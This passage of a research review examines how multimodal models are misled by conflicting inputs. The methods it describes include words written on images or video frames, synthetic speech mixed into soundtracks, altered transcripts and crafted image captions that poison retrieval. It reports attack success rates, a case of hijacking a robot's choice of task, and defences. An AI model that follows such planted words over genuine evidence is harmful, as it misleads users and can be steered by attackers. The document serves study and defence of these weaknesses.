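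Order should matter most when the channels are nearly balanced. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025), a forerunner of the weighted-sum account, found that models follow a channel less as its uncertainty grows relative to the other's. When the two are nearly balanced, the favoured answer switches back and forth across the network's layers. A passage of text and a picture of a similar passage may often be nearly balanced, which would help explain why reversing their order had such large effects.

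The two accounts are therefore compatible if the weights are specific to a combination of model, dataset and prompt layout. There is evidence for stable weights only within such a combination. Even with the same layout, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratio of text weight to image weight was 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on photographs. A direct test would be to put the text first, refit the weights and see whether the sum still predicts s.

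An attacker who cannot predict a product's preference from a benchmark can still test false passages on the product itself. The attacker may also be able to manipulate the order of the inputs, which can depend on search rankings in systems that retrieve documents. Li and colleagues suggest that before a high-risk action, a system should swap the order of the key evidence, ask again, and look more closely if the answer changes. This would catch conflicts in which the inputs have nearly equal influence, but it would miss a false passage strong enough to determine the answer in either position.

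## Misleading words spoken over a video or written on its frames

In the conflicts between text and images, the false words came through a separate channel. An attacker can also put misleading words into the picture or the soundtrack, where they share a channel with accurate evidence. For example, someone could stick a misleading label on an apple in a photograph or add a voice talking about horses to a video of a cat, leaving the apple and the cat visible. Researchers call this a typographic attack when the words are written, and newer work applies the same idea to speech.

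### Written labels and CLIP

OpenAI trained the image model CLIP on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP's image network that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider". This suggested that CLIP might mistake a written word for the object it names. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod.

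To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues overlaid the same text eight times on each of 1,000 photographs. They counted a success when a classifier built on CLIP's features changed its top answer to the one the text was meant to produce. The word "trash" produced "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, "shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2%, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The text altered only about 7 to 8% of the pixels.

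Later models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, on which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models dropped by an average of 26%. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) tested models on videos with a wrong answer option written on the frames. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 42.7% to 7.1%, far below chance, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 74.1% to 58.8%.

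### Defences against written words

CLIP's newer image networks divide a picture into patches and collect a summary in one extra token, the class token. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) examined what this token contained at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about an overlaid word appeared suddenly in the second half of the network. A few attention heads were bringing the word information into the token.

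Dyslexify stops those heads from writing to the class token. It ranks all heads by how much of their attention goes to patches with text, then works down the list. It switches off a head only if doing so improves accuracy on labelled pictures, and it stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by a full point. It switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy on pictures with misleading words rose by 17 to 22 points on one standard set. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading labels lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.

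Multimodal language models are harder to protect this way. Many of them use the tokens for individual patches, not just the class token, so the written word can still reach the language model. Hufe and colleagues warned of this limit, and a later study supports them. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduced a better way to identify the text-reading heads, which beat Dyslexify by an average of 6.1 points on CLIP models. But when they switched off such heads in seven multimodal language models, average accuracy under attack rose by only 0.01 to 1.7 points. They describe these gains as substantial, though Qwen3-VL-8B improved only from 70.1% to 71.7%.

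Another approach edits the picture rather than the model. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) first tested which property of the false words lowers accuracy. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the words raised accuracy only from 57.1% to 64.6%. Removing or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean pictures.

Their defence therefore makes two copies of the picture and replaces any text that might affect the answer with words irrelevant to the question and the scene, using different words in each copy. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original picture. This corrected 68 to 75% of the errors caused by attacks in four models, including GPT-4.1-mini. Prompting the models to look for suspicious text before answering corrected only 19 to 29%.

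Comparing the two copies is meant to protect pictures whose text matters. If the question is about a street sign, two different replacement words should give two different answers, and the system then uses the real sign. This doesn't always work. On ordinary questions that required reading, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept about 80% of its normal score with the comparison, but only 40% with a single edited copy.

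### A voice added to the soundtrack

Spoken words may be a more natural means of attack than written ones. Ghadiyaram (2026) points out in *When speech lies to the camera* that overlaid text often looks out of place, while narration is a normal part of video, and developers train models to transcribe it. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) tested the effect of mixing synthetic speech into a soundtrack while leaving every frame unchanged.

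For each question, they picked a wrong answer at random and had a synthetic voice state it. They doubled the voice's volume, repeated the sentence for the length of the clip and mixed the result into the original audio. The attacker needs no access to the model.

The main tests used 1,585 multiple-choice questions from the WorldSense benchmark that require both sight and sound. They also used MMA-Bench, which has separate questions about what a clip shows and what it sounds like. The table gives the share of correct answers and the attack success rate, both in percent, before and after the researchers added the speech.

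| Model | WorldSense: correct | WorldSense: attack success | MMA-Bench visual questions: correct | MMA-Bench visual questions: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.7 to 24.1 | 17.7 to 60.6 | 76.7 to 63.8 | 0.0 to 24.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 55.7 to 24.9 | 14.4 to 61.4 | 92.9 to 86.9 | 0.0 to 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.3 to 37.2 | 9.5 to 43.4 | 97.3 to 96.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
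| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1 to 51.7 | 10.0 to 32.2 | 97.1 to 97.0 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| PandaGPT | 29.5 to 29.4 | 25.3 to 25.8 | 28.8 to 18.5 | 0.0 to 0.8 |

The success rates before the attack are mostly due to chance. WorldSense questions have three wrong options, so about a third of a model's ordinary mistakes will match the wrong answer the attacker picked at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on 33% of the clean questions, and a third of that is 11%, close to the measured 10%. With the added speech, two-thirds of its wrong answers matched the attacker's choice. For Qwen3-Omni the share was 82%, so the speech was steering these models toward that choice and not just causing more mistakes.

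Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed on the visual questions of MMA-Bench. Its evidence was much stronger there than on WorldSense, since it could answer 97% of the questions, compared with 67%. In the weighted sum that Barua and colleagues fitted, the same false statement is more likely to overturn an answer with weak support than one with strong support.

Other differences may contribute. WorldSense lists four options, while MMA-Bench has 49 possible labels. On WorldSense the voice said "The answer is", followed by the text of the wrong option, and on MMA-Bench it said "This is an object of", followed by a label. The opening words can't be the whole explanation, because a third set of questions, Music-AVQA, also used "The answer is", and on its visual questions the success rate for Qwen3-Omni rose only from 2.2% to 8.1%.

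A weaker model can follow the speech even when the question is about the picture. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 13 points on the visual questions of MMA-Bench, although the frames still showed the right answer.

Unlike the other models, PandaGPT was almost unaffected by the misleading speech on WorldSense. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to its poor speech recognition. It scored little better than guessing even before the attack, so its apparent resistance doesn't show that it weighs conflicting inputs well.

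### Which features of the speech matter

An added voice might do harm simply by drowning out the original sound. The researchers tested this on WorldSense with noise and with speech unrelated to the question. The table shows attack success in percent.

| Added sound | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Unrelated speech | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| Letter of the wrong option | 23.2 | 33.5 |
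| Full text of the wrong option | 64.0 | 35.6 |
| Sentence written by GPT-4o-mini to suggest the wrong option | 81.8 | 61.4 |

Noise and unrelated speech changed accuracy by less than one point, so the effect depends on what the voice says. In the last row, a sentence tailored to the question worked better than the standard formula in both models, which indicates that the main results are not an upper limit.

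Louder and more frequent speech also worked better. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the success rate on WorldSense rose from 44% when the speech played once to 62% when it played 50 times. Changing the voice changed the rate by at most three points, and moving the speech within the clip had almost no effect.

In a separate test on 100 short sound clips, Qwen2.5-Omni identified 55% of the sounds when no speech was added. Adding a harmless sentence lowered this to between 48% and 51%, and adding a false one lowered it to 23%, whether it came early, in the middle or late. Accuracy was the same even though the late false sentence received 51% of the model's attention to the audio and the early one 43%. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' view that attention shares are a poor measure of influence.

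### Speech, on-screen text and prompt text

Chen and Ghadiyaram compared the effect of presenting the same false answer as speech, as writing on the frames or as text in the prompt. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Model | WorldSense: speech | WorldSense: on-screen text | WorldSense: prompt text | MMA-Bench visual: speech | MMA-Bench visual: on-screen text | MMA-Bench visual: prompt text |
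|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.6 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 24.3 | 50.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.3 | 49.8 | 36.6 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.4 | 56.7 | 53.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2 | 41.0 | 46.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Prompt text was the most effective form against Qwen2.5-Omni, but no single form was best against every model. On-screen text was more effective than speech in all eight comparisons here and in the four on MMA-Bench's sound questions. These results do not support Ghadiyaram's suggestion that attacks through speech may be more potent than the better-known ones through visible text, although the ranking could change with louder speech or smaller writing. A better reason to worry about speech is how ordinary it seems in a video.

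The researchers then corrupted the sound and the frames together. When both named the same wrong class, Qwen2.5-Omni gave that answer to 83% of the visual questions and 83% of the sound questions. If the two attacks had worked independently, the expected rate on the visual questions would have been 62%. The higher rate makes sense if the model adds up evidence, so that a false word too weak to change the answer alone can do so when a second one supports it.

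Gemini 3.7 Flash showed a similar effect on sound questions, where success was 6.7% with speech, 12.2% with on-screen text and 17.7% with both. On visual questions, adding speech to on-screen text did not raise success for Gemini 3.7 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When the speech and the writing named different wrong classes, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the written one on 57.6% of the visual questions and the spoken one on 20.5%. Its accuracy fell by 56 points, compared with 60 points when both named the same wrong class. Coordinating the channels therefore helps an attacker only a little in making the model fail, but a lot in getting it to give a particular answer.

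The written word also succeeded more often with contradictory speech than with no speech (57.6% against 50.3%). A simple sum of evidence wouldn't predict this, because speech about a third class doesn't support the written one. The extra contradiction may make the model rely less on the scene itself, but the experiment can't confirm that.

### What listeners noticed

Sixteen people watched videos, some with an added voice at one of seven volumes. They reported whether they thought someone had added a voice and how many words they understood. Separately, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 1,385 WorldSense questions with speech added at the same volumes. The table shows the results at four of these volumes, in percent.

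| Volume of added speech | Ratings that reported a voice | Ratings with at least some words understood | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3 |
| 0.05 | 22.7 | 13.6 | 21.9 |
| 0.1 | 34.8 | 8.7 | 25.1 |
| 0.25 | 69.6 | 34.8 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 54.7 |

In their introduction, Chen and Ghadiyaram describe an attack that most people cannot perceive and that raises success to 25.1%, but in their detailed discussion they give 21.9%. Both figures are correct: 25.1% is for volume 0.1, at which about a third of ratings reported a voice, and 21.9% is for volume 0.05.

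The study gives only limited evidence for a hidden attack. At volume 0.05, the speech raised success by less than four points over the muted condition. The study collected 180 ratings, about 22 for each condition, so the 22.7% probably represents five ratings. The listeners and the model also received different videos. Ordinary viewers might notice less than these participants, who knew to listen for a voice. But the large effects in the main tests came from speech at volume 2, which every listener noticed. Those attacks are more relevant to automated systems that process videos without anyone listening.

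### Choosing a task for a robot

A multimodal system might choose what a robot does next. In a test with ten household tasks and 20 starting scenes for each, Qwen2.5-Omni received two camera images and had to choose the task that matched a spoken instruction, such as to open a drawer. It chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials. Adding the harmless sentence "The lights are on" changed nothing, even when the words also appeared on the front camera image.

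The researchers then kept the real instruction and added a voice that named a different task. The model chose the attacker's task in 50 trials, and in 140 when the same words also appeared on the front camera image. No robot moved in these tests, so they measure only the choice of task.

The images show where objects are but not what the owner wants, so this is not quite a conflict of evidence. The model had two spoken instructions and little basis for telling which was genuine. A robot could check who is speaking or accept instructions only through a protected connection, and neither remedy requires it to weigh sight and sound better.

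Chen and Ghadiyaram also found that misleading speech can make a model less likely to recognise harmful videos.

### Evidence or instruction

The same doubt applies to the WorldSense results. Someone who narrates a video doesn't know which question a model will later receive, so "The answer is", followed by one of the options, is strange evidence about a scene. It is closer to an instruction, as in prompt injection. High success rates could therefore reflect instruction following as much as poor weighing of evidence. Chen and Ghadiyaram do not establish how much speech recognition, fusion and instruction following each contribute.

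The control tests suggest that the two models are misled for different reasons. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the letter of the wrong option worked almost as well as its full text (33.5% against 35.6%). A letter contains no information about the video, so this looks like obedience. With Qwen2.5-Omni, the letter raised the success rate only slightly, while the full text raised it to 64%. The content seems to affect that model more, although the model may also have had trouble recognising a single spoken letter.

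False speech can mislead models without mentioning an answer. The sentences on MMA-Bench described an object, and they still redirected Qwen2.5-Omni on 35% of the sound questions. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) gives more evidence from recordings in which spoken claims contradict the other sounds. Step-Audio-2-mini identified the order of sounds correctly 72.6% of the time without a spoken claim, 96.8% with a true one, and 7.5% with a false one. All five models in the study did worse with false claims than with true ones. The gap was smallest, at 3.5 to 14.1 points, when the question was whether a sound was present.

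Chen and Ghadiyaram also tracked how Qwen2.5-Omni's scores for the answer options changed from layer to layer. In a sample of 113 WorldSense questions, the model answered 28 correctly both with and without the added speech. In 27 of those 28 cases, the speech still raised the late-layer score of the attacker's option relative to the other wrong options. The speech can therefore affect the scores without changing the answer, as it would if the model were weighing it as evidence. The same pattern might appear if the model partly followed the speech as an instruction, so this result doesn't settle which of the two the model was doing.

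A more direct test would keep the content fixed and change only the form. For example, a narrator could say "She will thank everyone" without the words "The answer is". If the attack succeeded about as often, obedience would explain little of its success. Until someone runs such a test, the WorldSense figures are best taken as measuring vulnerability to spoken suggestions of any kind, and the results with plain descriptions are best taken as better evidence of skewing.

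### A reminder and fine-tuning

The researchers told Qwen2.5-Omni to treat spoken or written directions about its answer as untrusted and to rely on the scene and its sounds. Attack success on WorldSense fell only from 60.6% to 58.8%. Among the 1,585 attacked questions, 28 wrong answers became right with the reminder and 14 right answers became wrong. This small effect is weak evidence against the idea that models mainly obey the voice, because a model may also fail to follow the reminder.

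Fine-tuning worked somewhat better. The researchers trained the model on 998 ten-second clips in which a voice named the wrong sound, with the real sound as the correct answer. They trained a second copy on the same clips without the voice, to separate the effect of the attack examples from the effect of extra training.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked | Attack success |
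|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7 | 24.1 | 60.6 |
| With reminder | 49.3 | 25.0 | 58.8 |
| Trained on clean clips | 49.8 | 25.4 | 58.3 |
| Trained on attacked clips | 48.6 | 28.1 | 52.0 |

Of the 8.6-point reduction, 2.3 points also appeared after training on clean clips, which leaves about 6 points for the attack examples. Two repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results. Even after training on the attack examples, the model gave the attacker's answer to more than half of the questions.

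Accuracy rose less than attack success fell because some of the answers that no longer matched the attacker's were still wrong. The copy trained on clean clips gave the attacker's answer to 924 questions. The copy trained on attacked clips gave a different answer to 107 of those questions, but only 59 of the new answers were correct and the other 48 were wrong.

Deng and colleagues gained 43 points in accuracy from fine-tuning on about the same number of examples with true and false text. The training here was less like the test. It used short clips with sound labels, and its false speech was quieter, occurred only once, and had a different voice and wording. Training on examples closer to WorldSense might help more, but a real attacker could choose words and voices that the training did not include.

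## False transcripts and false image metadata

A recording often comes with a transcript, and a photograph often comes with metadata showing when and where it was taken. These written records are easier to alter than the recording or photograph, and altering them leaves the original intact. Unlike the false passages discussed earlier, they are presented as descriptions of the recording or photograph they accompany.

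The effect of a false transcript depends largely on the system's design. In a pipeline, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and a language model answers from that text alone, so it can't check the transcript against the sound. An audio-language model receives both the sound and any text in the prompt, and the two compete to influence its answer.

### One missing word in a pipeline

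The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says, "The nurse confirmed on the phone this morning that Mr Hall is not allergic to penicillin and can start treatment." The sentence has 20 words. If the recogniser misses only the word "not", its error rate is 1/20, or 5%, but in the transcript Mr Hall is allergic to penicillin. If it misses "on the phone this morning" instead, the error rate is 25%, but a question about the allergy still gets the right answer.

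*An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (Pulikodan et al., 2025) therefore proposes a different measure for applications built on language models, which can correct some recognition errors themselves.

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, measured how speech recognition errors affect the final answers. They had a synthetic voice read 1,500 Korean questions, added noise at seven levels and transcribed the results with OpenAI's Whisper. Four language models then answered from the transcribed question and a correct written passage. On clean speech, Whisper got about 3% of the characters wrong, and the models scored almost as well as they had with perfect text. Under the heaviest noise, Whisper got 50% wrong, and the models kept only 63% to 71% of their perfect-text score. The larger models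 lost about as much as the smaller ones.

A single wrong character can change the meaning of a question in Korean, where one syllable often carries a whole unit of meaning. In one example, "the Qing dynasty" became "the first dynasty". Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 53% of the 1,206 questions that had exactly one wrong character, and 73% of all the questions when it had perfect text. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different mixes of questions. Telling the models that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors did not help. It changed the scores of the two largest models by at most 0.6 points and lowered SOLAR-10.7B's score from 51.6% to 48.2%.

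Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an audio-language model built on Qwen2.5-7B, answered 76.1% of the questions correctly on clean speech and 55.5% under the heaviest noise. The pipeline of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.3% and 45.6%. Transcription errors can't explain the whole difference, because Qwen2.5-7B reached only 72.9% even with perfect text. But Qwen2.5-Omni's lead grew from 3.8 to 9.9 points as the noise increased, which suggests that the transcripts lost information that was still in the audio.

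The effect of recognition errors also depends on the task. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) found that errors in recognizing Persian speech carried over into answers that depend directly on what someone said, but had little effect on individual multiple-choice reasoning questions.

An attacker can also design noise to disrupt speech recognition. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) adds sound to a user's speech so that an audio-language model no longer recognises the command. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) attacks live speech by using a language model to predict the speaker's next words. The method takes an average of 0.6 seconds to generate three seconds of interference. Few published studies seem to measure how such attacks change a model's later answers. Jung and Choi's results roughly indicate how much harm garbled speech does, but an attacker who could remove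 a chosen word, such as "not", might do more harm with a much lower error rate.

Even a perfect transcript can mislead, because it leaves out the speaker's tone. In *When Text Misleads*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 501 questions about recorded conversations. In 333 of them, the words alone suggested a plausible but wrong answer, and the way people spoke pointed to the right one. Strong language models that saw only the transcript scored over 90% when words and voice agreed, but 33% to 48% when they conflicted. Eight audio-language models did no better on the conflicting questions, scoring 34% to 47%, though the text-only models they were compared with, such as Claude Opus 4.7, were stronger language models.

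One remedy for a pipeline is to describe tone in the transcript. When Lu and colleagues added notes on tone, pauses and interruptions, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 33.0% to 43.2% on the conflicts, but Opus 4.7 improved only from 45.3% to 46.8%.

### False descriptions of a sound

In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how audio-language models respond when text contradicts a recording. Their benchmark, MCR-BENCH, has 3,000 items in three tasks: answering questions about everyday sounds, naming vocal sounds such as coughs and sighs, and recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Each recording came with a true, false or irrelevant description, and the prompt warned that the description might be inaccurate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

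| Model | Everyday sounds: recording alone | With false text | Vocal sounds: recording alone | With false text | Emotions: recording alone | With false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 87.5 | 1.5 | 85.4 | 11.8 | 41.8 | 0.0 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio-7B | 72.8 | 1.3 | 65.2 | 7.1 | 49.9 | 0.1 |
| SALMONN-7B | 62.2 | 1.7 | 60.5 | 25.1 | 25.1 | 0.1 |
| Audio-Flamingo2 | 68.0 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 1.3 | 30.8 | 15.9 |

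Qwen2-Audio-Instruct had a flip rate of 98.3% on everyday sounds. (The paper's formula divides by all questions, but this figure is only possible as a share of the answers that were right without text.) The model was about as confident in its answers with false descriptions as with true ones.

These rates are far higher than most of those for false passages shown with images. One reason is that the text answered the question directly. For the question "Are people speaking?", the false description would be "There are no people speaking". With true descriptions, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct scored 100%. On emotions, the models also got little from the recordings that could counter the text, since none of them scored above 50% from the sound alone.

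### The same words as sound and as text

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, used transcripts instead of descriptions and changed only one element in each, such as a number, an adjective, a time or a "not". The benchmark, ALME, has 57,602 items in eight languages and uses recordings of real speakers. Each question offered two answers, one matching the recording and one matching the false transcript. Billa warned the models in the prompt that the transcript might be wrong and instructed them to answer from the recording.

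In the most informative test, a control, Billa replaced each recording with Whisper's transcript of it. The model then had to choose between two texts, given the same information as before about which to trust. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Correct from the recording alone | Follows the false transcript over the recording | Follows the false transcript over Whisper's |
|---|---|---|---|
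| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2 | 16.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 23.2 | 0.9 |
| Ultravox | 82.2 | 48.8 | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9 | 63.2 | – |

Gemini and GPT-4o almost always chose the right source when both were text, but were much less reliable when one was audio. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, because with only two options, a model that mishears the key word and picks the wrong answer counts as following the transcript. Qwen2-Audio was wrong on 22% of the questions even without a false transcript, so mishearing could explain part of its result. Mishearing can't explain most of Gemini's result, since its error rate without a false transcript was less than 3%. The control test also left out the 7% of items in which Whisper got the key word wrong.

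Billa concludes that the models understand the sound but have trouble weighing it against text. But the blur experiments with photographs showed that good accuracy from one channel alone doesn't mean its evidence is strong. If a recording gives weaker evidence than the same words in writing, the models would follow the false transcript more often even if they weighted both channels equally. All four models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

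Adding a "not" to the transcript misled the models more often than removing one. GPT-4o followed the transcript in 37.0% of cases with an added "not" and 19.5% of cases with a missing one. For Gemini, the figures were 29.2% and 17.0%, but the gap almost disappeared in a test limited to English and Japanese. Overall, Gemini followed false transcripts far more often in Chinese (31.8% of items) than in English (8.1%).

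The order of the inputs can matter here too. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the test with synthetic voices. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came after the recording, but in only about half when the recording came last. Ultravox followed the text in 56% to 66% of cases, whatever the order.

### Whether the sound's answer survives inside the model

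A model that follows false text may have failed to detect the relevant sound, or it may have detected the sound and overridden it. In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases by running each question twice, once with the recording and the false text and once with the recording alone. In each run they calculated the log-odds of the answer supported by the recording against the answer supported by the text. If the log-odds are positive without the text and negative with it, the text has reversed the model's preference.

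This happened in 64.1% of cases, averaged over five open models and four tasks (the three from MCR-BENCH and the English part of ALME). The models gave the answer that matched the sound 76.6% of the time without the text, but 18.0% of the time with it. On ALME, they were right on 96.5% of the items from the recording alone. The text reversed their preference on 57.5% of the items, a flip rate of about 60%.

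Gao and colleagues then took such cases and copied the network's internal state from the run without text into the run with text. Copying the state at the point where the model begins its answer restored the answer that matched the sound 81% of the time, while copying it at the words of the question never did. The text therefore seems to override the sound late, as the model settles on an answer. The exception was emotion recognition, where the models often got the answer wrong from the recording alone and copying the state restored only half of the answers.

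A voice can also contradict a transcript even when the words match. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) used cases such as a woman's voice with text describing the speaker as a man. Six models followed the text in 78% of conflicts over emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm. In Qwen2-Audio, a simple classifier could read the speaker's sex from the model's internal state with 100% accuracy, so the information had reached the language model. *One Waveform, Two Stories* cautions that such findings may not apply when both claims are in the same recording, as with speech added to a soundtrack.

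### What prompts and training change

Billa tried four prompts on Gemini, using the English and Japanese items:

| What the prompt said about the transcript | Follows the false transcript |
|---|---|
| It may contain errors | 19.0% |
| Someone has deliberately corrupted it | 3.8% |
| Ignore it completely | 7.9% |
| It may contain errors, so first transcribe the recording, then answer | 33.0% |

Telling the model that the transcript was corrupt worked better than ordering it to ignore the transcript. But a defender can only say this truthfully after learning that the transcript is false, and the test didn't measure how much the warning would reduce accuracy when the transcript is right. Having the model write its own transcript first made the results worse, perhaps because the false transcript influenced its own. A transcript from a separate recogniser, as in the control test, looks like a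 more promising check if the recording is clear enough.

Prompting helped Qwen2-Audio-Instruct less. When Wang and colleagues warned the model that it tended to rely too much on text, its accuracy on everyday sounds with false descriptions rose from 1.5% to either 6.9% or 17.4% (the paper gives both figures). The warning had no effect on its accuracy on emotions and vocal sounds.

Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 mismatched examples raised its accuracy with false text to 42.1% on everyday sounds and 43.8% on emotions. The emotion score is about as high as the model could get from the recording alone. However, its accuracy with true descriptions of emotions fell from 100% to 60.6%, so it had partly learned to ignore the text, even when it was true. On vocal sounds, which the training examples did not include, its accuracy with false text rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%.

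Billa found that how often a model follows false transcripts depends on which part of it is trained. Ultravox followed them in 49.4% of the test items before training. Training its language model lowered this to 25.5%, while training only the layer that converts sound into tokens raised it to 75.9%. With either kind of training, accuracy from the recording alone fell from 80% to about 55%. Training the language model also helped more in English, where the rate of following false transcripts fell from 37% to 8%, than in Chinese, where it fell from 57% to 50%.

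Some methods work while the model is running, without changing its parameters. In back-patching, Cho and colleagues copied the internal states for the sound from late layers into earlier ones, which raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 35% to 46%. They aimed for 50%, which they call balance between the channels, but a model that guessed between the two options would also reach it. When Banerjee and colleagues tried back-patching on 300 similar items with a different synthetic voice, it changed the outcome on 26, improving 14 and worsening 12. The method may be sensitive to its settings.

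Gao and colleagues instead combine the scores from their two runs:

new score = J + α(A − J)

Here J is an answer's score with both channels, A is its score with the recording alone, and α lies between 0 and 1. If both runs give the same answer, α is 0. Otherwise α grows with the top answer's lead in the recording-only run. On three tasks, this method brought accuracy with false text to 54%, compared with 65% for fine-tuning. The method depends on the recording being the reliable channel. If an attacker altered the recording and left the transcript alone, the method would move the model towards the false answer.

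### Image metadata and who can change it

A digital photograph can carry several kinds of written record, which differ in how easily someone can falsify them.

| Record | Examples | Who can change it | Usual route to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera data (EXIF) | Time, coordinates, camera model, exposure | Anyone who has the file | An application copies it into the prompt |
| Captions and tags | Description, keywords, alternative text on a web page | Uploaders, editors and website staff | Search index or prompt |
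| Medical image header (DICOM) | Patient's name, age and sex, body part | Hospital staff and software with access to the file | Prompt or a separate input |
| Signed provenance (C2PA) | Device, signer, editing history | Anyone can delete it, but changing it invalidates the signature | A verification tool reports the result |

Most vision-language models receive an image's pixels but not its metadata. A false date or place therefore matters only if an application passes it to the model or uses it to choose which images the model receives. Metadata can also be wrong without an attacker, for example when a camera's clock is wrong.

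Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, tested false captions in a system that searches a collection of captioned images and passes the best matches to a vision-language model. The search score combines how well the image and the caption each match the question:

score = α × image match + (1 − α) × caption match

The attacker can't change the image match but can write a caption that fits the question closely. If α is 0.5, a genuine entry with an image match of 0.3 and a caption match of 0.7 scores 0.5. A false caption that matches at 0.85 raises the score of the same image to 0.575, so that entry ranks first.

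The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write several candidate captions containing a chosen false answer. They discarded those that fitted the image poorly and kept the one closest to the question. Adding one false caption per question lowered the accuracy of a system that combined the CLIP search model with LLaVA from 59.6% to 41.3% on one dataset and from 38.3% to 7.9% on another. Rewording the questions hardly weakened the attack.

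The highest attack success rate, 91.6%, came from a set-up with the search model SigLIP, which found the right image for only 15% of the questions even without an attack. The measure counts any answer that appears somewhere in the false caption as a success. With CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, the success rate was 50%, although the search had returned the false caption for only 40% of the questions, so some of the answers counted as successes must have had another cause.

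This experiment also combines two effects, because a false caption can change both which image the model receives and how the model interprets it. A cleaner test would use the same photograph throughout, change only one metadata field and measure how often the model's answer changes. For example, it could pair a photograph of a snowy street with a date in July, or one of a Paris shop sign with coordinates in Madrid. Few such tests seem to exist for times, places, camera settings or patient fields, so it is hard to say how much weight models give these fields.

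### Checking the camera data against the pixels

One defence is to check whether a photograph's pixels are consistent with the camera named in its metadata. Lenses, sensors and compression leave faint traces in the pixels. In *EXIF as Language* (2023), Zheng, Shrivastava and Owens converted camera metadata to text and trained two networks together, one on small image patches and one on the text. The networks learned to give similar vectors to a patch and the metadata from the same photograph, much as CLIP matches pictures with captions.

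The researchers mainly used this to find pasted regions. Patches from one photograph should have similar vectors, so a region from another camera stands out. In principle, one could also compare the patches with the stated camera data and flag a poor match.

The check can only cover metadata fields that leave a trace in the image. A false date or patient name passes because neither affects how the camera processes the image. An attacker can also keep the genuine camera data and change only the coordinates. Comparing the caption with the image does not solve this problem. Edemacu and Shokri selected false captions to match the images, and found that they matched about as well as the real ones.

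Resizing or recompressing a genuine photograph can also cause false alarms by altering the traces. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) found that common image encoders pick up such traces during ordinary training when camera and processing details happen to correlate with what the pictures show. This makes the encoders useful for spotting fake images but fragile when cameras and processing methods change.

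### Signed provenance

A cryptographic signature reveals changes to any field it covers, even if the field leaves no trace in the pixels. Under C2PA, an industry standard, a camera calculates a short digest of the image and its data, then signs the digest with a secret key. A certificate identifies the signer. If anyone later changes a signed pixel or date, the signature no longer matches. But the signature only proves that the file is unchanged since a particular device signed it, so a file that contained false data when it was signed still passes the check.

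Nikon introduced C2PA signatures for its Z6III camera in August 2025. In early September, a user named Adam Horshack put a memory card holding a photograph from a camera without signatures into the Z6III. He then used the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode to combine the photograph with a black frame, shot with the lens cap on. The Z6III signed the result as its own photograph, so Horshack did not need to steal a key or break the encryption. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the image passed the official online verification tool.

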